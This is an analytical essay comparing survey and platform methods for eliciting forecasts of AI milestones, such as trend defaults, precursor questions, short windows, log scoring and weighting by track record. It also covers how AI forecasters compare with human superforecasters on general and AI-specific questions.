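Organizers can change how they ask for forecasts, though they can't do much about what forecasters believe. A way of asking catches a jump if it raises the forecast to at least 20% before the outcome is known. It should also do little harm on questions that forecasters already got right, because doubling every probability would catch some jumps but also cause many false alarms.

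Most of the evidence comes from hindsight. No experiment seems to have compared the accuracy of forecasts made in different formats on the same AI milestone questions. Existing experiments either measure how much the format changes people's answers or test accuracy on other subjects.

| Method | Jump it might have caught | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure current ability first | Virology test | One accidental comparison, and hindsight |
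| Ask what exists in private | Virology test | Hindsight |
| Ask for three separate dates | None, but it would have clarified the Navier–Stokes forecasts | Hindsight |
| Fix the probability and ask for the year | None for certain | Experiments show earlier dates, not better ones |
| Average with the mean, not the median | None for certain | Reanalysis of survey answers |
| Score with the log rule | None for certain | Arithmetic |
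| Ask about short windows | None within the window itself | Arithmetic |
| Ask about precursors | Riemann, for a 2027 deadline | A small study, and hindsight |
| Start from the trend | FrontierMath, nearly | Results on other questions, and hindsight |
| Remove old entries | None on its own | Hindsight |
| Weight people by their record | None for certain | Studies of geopolitical forecasts |

None of these ways of asking would clearly have caught the 2022 MATH score. Forecasting Olympiad gold didn't require a new one, because live forecasts already put its probability in the middle range.

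### Measuring current ability first

Organizers can run the best available models on a test before the survey and show forecasters the scores. This would almost certainly have worked for the virology test, which AI passed within about two months of the survey's end. Few forecasters would have given a date after 2030 if they had seen the models' scores next to those of the virologists.

The closest thing to an experiment came when OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score partway through the AI Digest survey. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes forecasts as much higher afterwards, and the median rose by about 40 points. Respondents were not randomly assigned to answer before or after the news, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a large change.

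The later group forecast too high, partly because OpenAI's figure for o3 was above anything Epoch AI measured. To avoid such false alarms, organizers should measure the score under the question's own rules rather than copy it from an announcement.

Testing every model is expensive, and language models may be able to estimate some of the missing results. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (2026), language models correctly picked the AI system that scored higher on a benchmark in 77% to 80% of pairs. They were less accurate on systems released after their training data ended, which forecasters most need to know about, but still more accurate than a ranking by release date.

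Current scores would not have helped with MATH in 2021, because the forecasters already knew the best model scored about 7%. They wouldn't have helped much with Navier–Stokes either, since OpenAI didn't begin training the model that solved it until late August 2026.

### Asking what exists in private

A forecast of a future event can leave out the chance that somebody has already done it. If that chance is q, and the chance of a new success before the deadline is otherwise r, the forecast should be

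q + (1 − q)r

provided that any existing success will become public in time. With an r of 2% and a q of 5%, this comes to 6.9%.

For famous mathematics problems, q is usually tiny. OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof for three days before publishing it, and Alpöge had the Riemann proof for four. From the start of 2026 to 20 November, the six Millennium problems that were open in January spent a combined 1,870 days or so without a public solution. Somebody privately had a proof on seven of those days, or 0.4%. A forecaster asked about a random problem on a random day would have had little reason to set q much higher than that. There is more reason to do so when a rumor prompts the question, or when someone suddenly asks about the next 40 days, which was the hint that Mowshowitz says Claude missed.

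A more useful question may be whether a company has a much stronger unreleased model or is preparing an attempt. Before the 2025 olympiad, traders could have separately estimated the chance of a serious attempt and the chance that it would succeed. Multiplying a 90% chance of an attempt by Epoch AI's 70% chance of success would have given a forecast of 63% when the price was 38%.

Knowing about private models can also mislead forecasters. In September 2026, someone who knew about OpenAI's new model might have raised their forecasts for all six open Millennium problems, though the model solved only one of them.

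### Achievement, announcement and official resolution

Forecasters can also give three dates for one event: when somebody achieves it, when the public hears of it, and when the question officially resolves. For Navier–Stokes, the first two were 5 and 8 September 2026, and the Clay Institute can't award a prize before September 2028.

Asking for all three dates would have made Dan Mayland's forecasts much easier to interpret. His 2% for 2027 was about the institute's decision, and his 40% for 2030 implies at least a 40% chance of a published proof by the end of 2028. He told the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that a badly defined question can lead to "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". He also noticed that people could disagree about what it means for AI to "substantially assist", and asking for all three dates would not fix that disagreement.

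This method should cause few false alarms, because it separates beliefs people already hold and gives them no reason to expect faster progress. For the same reason, it wouldn't have caught the Navier–Stokes jump. Even if every expert on the panel had allowed for the two-year wait, their median implied only about a 12% chance of a proof by September 2026. The date of the achievement is also hard to check unless the developers disclose it.

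### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts decides at random whether a respondent gets fixed years or fixed probabilities, so the difference between the two formats is a real experimental result. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023 before any curve fitting:

| Milestone | Years until a given probability | Probability within given years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10%: 5 years; 50%: 20 years; 90%: 50 years | 10 years: 10%; 20 years: 30%; 40 years: 50% |
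| Machines can do the same for every occupation | 10%: 40 years; 50%: 70 years; 90%: 100 years | 10 years: 0%; 20 years: 2%; 50 years: 10% |

For tasks, a 50% chance was 20 years away in one question format and 40 in the other, even before any curve fitting. The format also affected answers about single occupations. For retail sales, people asked for a probability by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

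Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues report a combined median date of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. They don't know why. The occupation question came after questions about four specific jobs and the job likely to be hardest to automate, which may have made people more cautious. It also didn't tell respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys, conducted in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

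Asking for dates at fixed probabilities would have brought the forecasts closer to what happened in the six cases, because this format produces earlier dates. This judgment relies on hindsight, and the format would presumably also bring forward the dates of events that people already expected too early. It has been more reliable in forecasts of other quantities, especially for identifying skilled forecasters, but that doesn't show that it gives better dates for AI.

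Neither format included a question about the near future. The nearest fixed year was usually ten years away, so nobody had to say how likely a Millennium solution was within two years. Adding that question would probably have been more useful than choosing between the formats.

### Fitted curves and averages

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet replacing these curves with ones that match every answer hardly changed the combined forecast.

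The choice between mean and median matters much more. For machines doing every task within ten years, the mean of the raw answers was 18.3% and the median was 10%. For machines doing every occupation, the mean was 6% and the median was zero. In both cases a minority expected the event soon, and the median barely depends on how high their probabilities were.

Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. His combined forecast for tasks and occupations reaches 20% in 2048 and 50% in 2073. The published forecast for tasks alone, which uses the mean, reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. Some of the difference comes from including the occupation answers.

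Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the geometric mean gives 3.2% and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the geometric mean falls to 1.0%, but the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%. When a few very confident skeptics are wrong, the geometric mean would make the jump larger.

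The ordinary mean therefore looks best for noticing a minority that expects an event soon. It also raises false alarms easily, since one person at 100% and nine at 0% produce a forecast of 10%. Even the mean didn't give enough warning of Navier–Stokes. AI Impacts used it in its 2023 survey, and the combined forecast still put a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2050.

### Very small probabilities

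People's answers are especially unstable when the probability is small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers may be less sensitive to how the question is asked because they are used to working with numbers.

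Nobody can say which answers were more accurate. But if examples of very rare events have the same effect on forecasts of AI milestones, they would make forecasters do worse on the questions that jumped. Organizers could ask some people for a percentage and others for odds, and treat a large difference as a sign that neither number means much.

Log scoring gives forecasters a stronger reason than Brier scoring to think about small probabilities. Suppose the true chance is 2% and a forecaster says 0.5%. Under the Brier score, this error adds as much to the average penalty as saying 51.5% when the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds nearly 30 times as much as the second. Forecasters do best under both rules by reporting what they believe, so log scoring wouldn't raise the forecast of someone who sincerely believes 0.5%, but it would give them more reason to check that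 belief.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most of the winning bots in its tournaments keep their forecasts between a fixed minimum and maximum. A 2% minimum would have cut Claude's penalty on the Riemann proof roughly in half, but would still have left the forecast far below 20%.

### Short windows with an explicit hazard rate

Organizers can ask every quarter how likely an event is in the next three months, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the answer is h and stays the same, the chance over n quarters is

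1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A 4% chance per quarter comes to 15% over a year and 56% over five years. A forecaster who says 4% for the next quarter but only 20% for the next five years must expect the quarterly chance to fall sharply, and organizers can ask why.

Questions with short windows also resolve sooner. If a panel gives each of twenty-five events a 4% chance, about one should happen, so the panel could find out within a year or two whether its low forecasts are too low. If AI failed to win gold at an olympiad, for instance, a forecaster who had thought a win unlikely would get credit that year instead of in 2030.

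The rate doesn't have to be constant. The olympiad takes place once a year, so the natural window to forecast is the next contest. For the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters could have raised the rate after each of the autumn's results.

Almost any forecast for a short window will be low, so this method can't prevent jumps within the window. But it can show a rising rate early enough to change forecasts for later deadlines. Short windows may also make forecasters feel that nothing will happen soon, as Claude's 0.05% for 40 days suggests. Converting each answer to a yearly rate is a simple way to check for this.

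### Chains of precursor questions

Forecasters can also say in advance which precursors would change their minds, and by how much. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, and thinks a certain precursor is ten times as likely to appear if the event is near as it is otherwise. If the precursor appears, her odds become 10 to 49, or about 17%. A second independent precursor of the same strength would raise her forecast to about 67%.

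A single precursor this strong would therefore still leave the forecast just below the middle range. Out of 1,000 such questions, the event should happen in 20. If the precursor appears before half of those events and in 5% of the other 980 cases, it will appear 59 times, and the event will follow ten times. The forecast should then be 17%, and people who treat the precursor as proof that the event is coming will usually be wrong.

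The quasi-Riemann result in October 2026 was a natural precursor to a full proof. Anyone who had decided in July that such a result would make a full proof ten times as likely would have had to raise their forecast a lot, but the yearly chance implied by the Metaculus median only about doubled over the whole period. However, it is easy to choose the right precursor and ratio in hindsight.

Chains of precursors also tend to leave out other routes to the event. If each of three steps has a 50% chance given the steps before it, that route has a 12.5% chance, but the event may happen some other way. Before the 2025 olympiad, a chain based on formal proof systems such as AlphaProof would have left out the language models that won gold.

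A little experimental evidence suggests that better precursor questions exist. Researchers interviewed experts to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Based on eight superforecasters' conditional forecasts, these questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two platforms (p = 0.025). This measures how much the superforecasters expected the answers to change their forecasts, not whether those forecasts would become more accurate.

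### The trend as a default

A survey can show forecasters what would happen if the current trend continued and ask for a reason whenever they depart from it. In the XPT, even the combined forecast could not beat simply extending the trend. Epoch AI thinks one of the two main reasons for the low Cybench forecasts was that respondents did not extend existing benchmark trends. This is a guess based on a few dozen written explanations, in which people said the test would be hard but didn't explain how they got from that to their number.

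Mayland used the method on a different LEAP question, about the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. He forecast that it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, so using a default can lower a forecast as well as raise it. Mayland expected regulation and manufacturing to slow adoption more than the experts did. The outcome for 2027 isn't known yet.

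For FrontierMath, extending a straight line through the scores the panel had seen gives 77% at the end of 2027. If we center the typical expert's range on that figure and keep its width in log-odds, the chance of a score of 90% or more is about 16%. The panel's actual forecast implied about 4%. Using the trend line as the default would have made the forecast much better, but it would still have rated the jump unlikely.

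A trend line in log-odds would have predicted the jump, but the same line predicted 77% for the end of 2025, when the score was 40%. Organizers have to choose the scale and the starting date before they know which works. They could show both lines and let forecasters argue for one. LEAP asked its members for written reasons, but its forecasts were still low, so forecasters would have to address the trend directly in their arguments. Trend lines can't help with problems like the Riemann hypothesis, which have no series of scores to extend.

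### Old entries and forecasters' records

Metaculus has a button for confirming old forecasts. It could also remove any forecast that its author hasn't confirmed within, say, three months. This would have corrected for stale forecasts, whether they were too high or too low.

Removing inactive forecasters might not have changed much. The Metaculus question on an AI working alone had only 17 forecasters, and removing the inactive ones could have left a handful. The fresh forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters in autumn 2026 were low too. For the XPT, the rule would have left no olympiad forecast by 2025, which would at least have stopped people from reading 2.3% as a current opinion.

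Platforms could also give more weight to people who have been accurate before. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and concluded that skill is fairly stable. Its method adjusts for how long before the outcome each forecast was made, since late forecasts are easier. But Todd found that superforecasters, whose records come mostly from geopolitics, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. For AI questions, a forecaster's record on earlier AI questions seems more relevant than a record in geopolitics.

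Such records are still short, and one surprise can affect many questions at once. Suppose one forecaster gives each of four milestones 20%, another gives each 5%, and all four happen. If the milestones are independent, the results favor the first forecaster by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. If they all depend on the same burst of progress, the results favor her by only 4 to 1. A platform that treated related milestones as independent would give most of its weight to whoever had been most optimistic, and its forecasts could suffer if progress then slowed.

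Optimists have also predicted too much progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares its staff's earlier forecasts with the results. The forecasts were good for Cybench but too high for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Collecting forecasts from the same people every year, as this survey does, is probably the best way to build a record long enough to be useful.

### AI forecasters on general questions

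AI systems can answer the same question every day, which would solve the problem of old entries. They are also cheap enough to use on hundreds of precursor questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Whether any of this helps depends on how accurate the systems' forecasts are.

By 2026 the best AI systems were close to top human forecasters on general questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench uses questions generated from public data, such as economic statistics, and questions from prediction platforms. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.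 The institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on the newer questions, and the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some platform questions only require looking up data, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also raises the more serious possibility that AI systems are copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

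This may matter more for jumps than the overall ranking. A system that copies market prices can be very accurate on average and still repeat the market's mistakes. It would have given the Riemann hypothesis a low probability because the market did.

Metaculus compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points per question. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* for 2026, they led by 1.25 points, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.247). *AI forecasting in 2026*, written before those results, found the professionals ahead in every comparison.

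AI has done better in open contests. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI and human forecasters are equal.

### AI forecasters on AI milestones

The skill doesn't seem to have carried over fully to AI questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI's model did so in September. Some experts he spoke to don't think AI questions pose a special problem, and a single miss at 5% can't settle whether they do.

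In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on questions made from 4,760 events between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of which concerned AI. The models had to judge whether a scientific advance would happen by a certain date and, in a separate task, say when it would happen.

On the yes-or-no questions, the models did about as well as a coin toss. GPT-5.4 got 49.1% right, while always answering no would have scored 57%. This is less bad than it sounds, because many of the questions paired a real finding with a slightly altered, false version, so a model had to guess fine details of an experiment. That is a different task from forecasting whether AI will reach a score or prove a theorem.

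The models' dates were also too late. GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months, and GPT-4o's was 26 months. Some of this lateness comes from how the test selected events. It only included events that had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. For events after that cutoff, the model's dates could be at most seven months too early, but they could be years too late. Even a calibrated forecaster would appear to predict late dates on this test, because it leaves out events that hadn't happened yet.

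One question avoided this problem because the researchers wrote it before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%. The models had been told this score and had to predict when the best score would reach 83%. They all predicted a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. This is only one question, but it is the kind of forecast that matters here.

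Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI events, giving both the same background material. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and were also better at dates. The events had already happened, so some participants may have half-remembered them despite instructions to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so the result is weak evidence about the specialized systems of late 2026.

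AI also may not yet be able to handle long chains of precursors. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts he consulted expect gradual improvement, and the institute is working on a new test.
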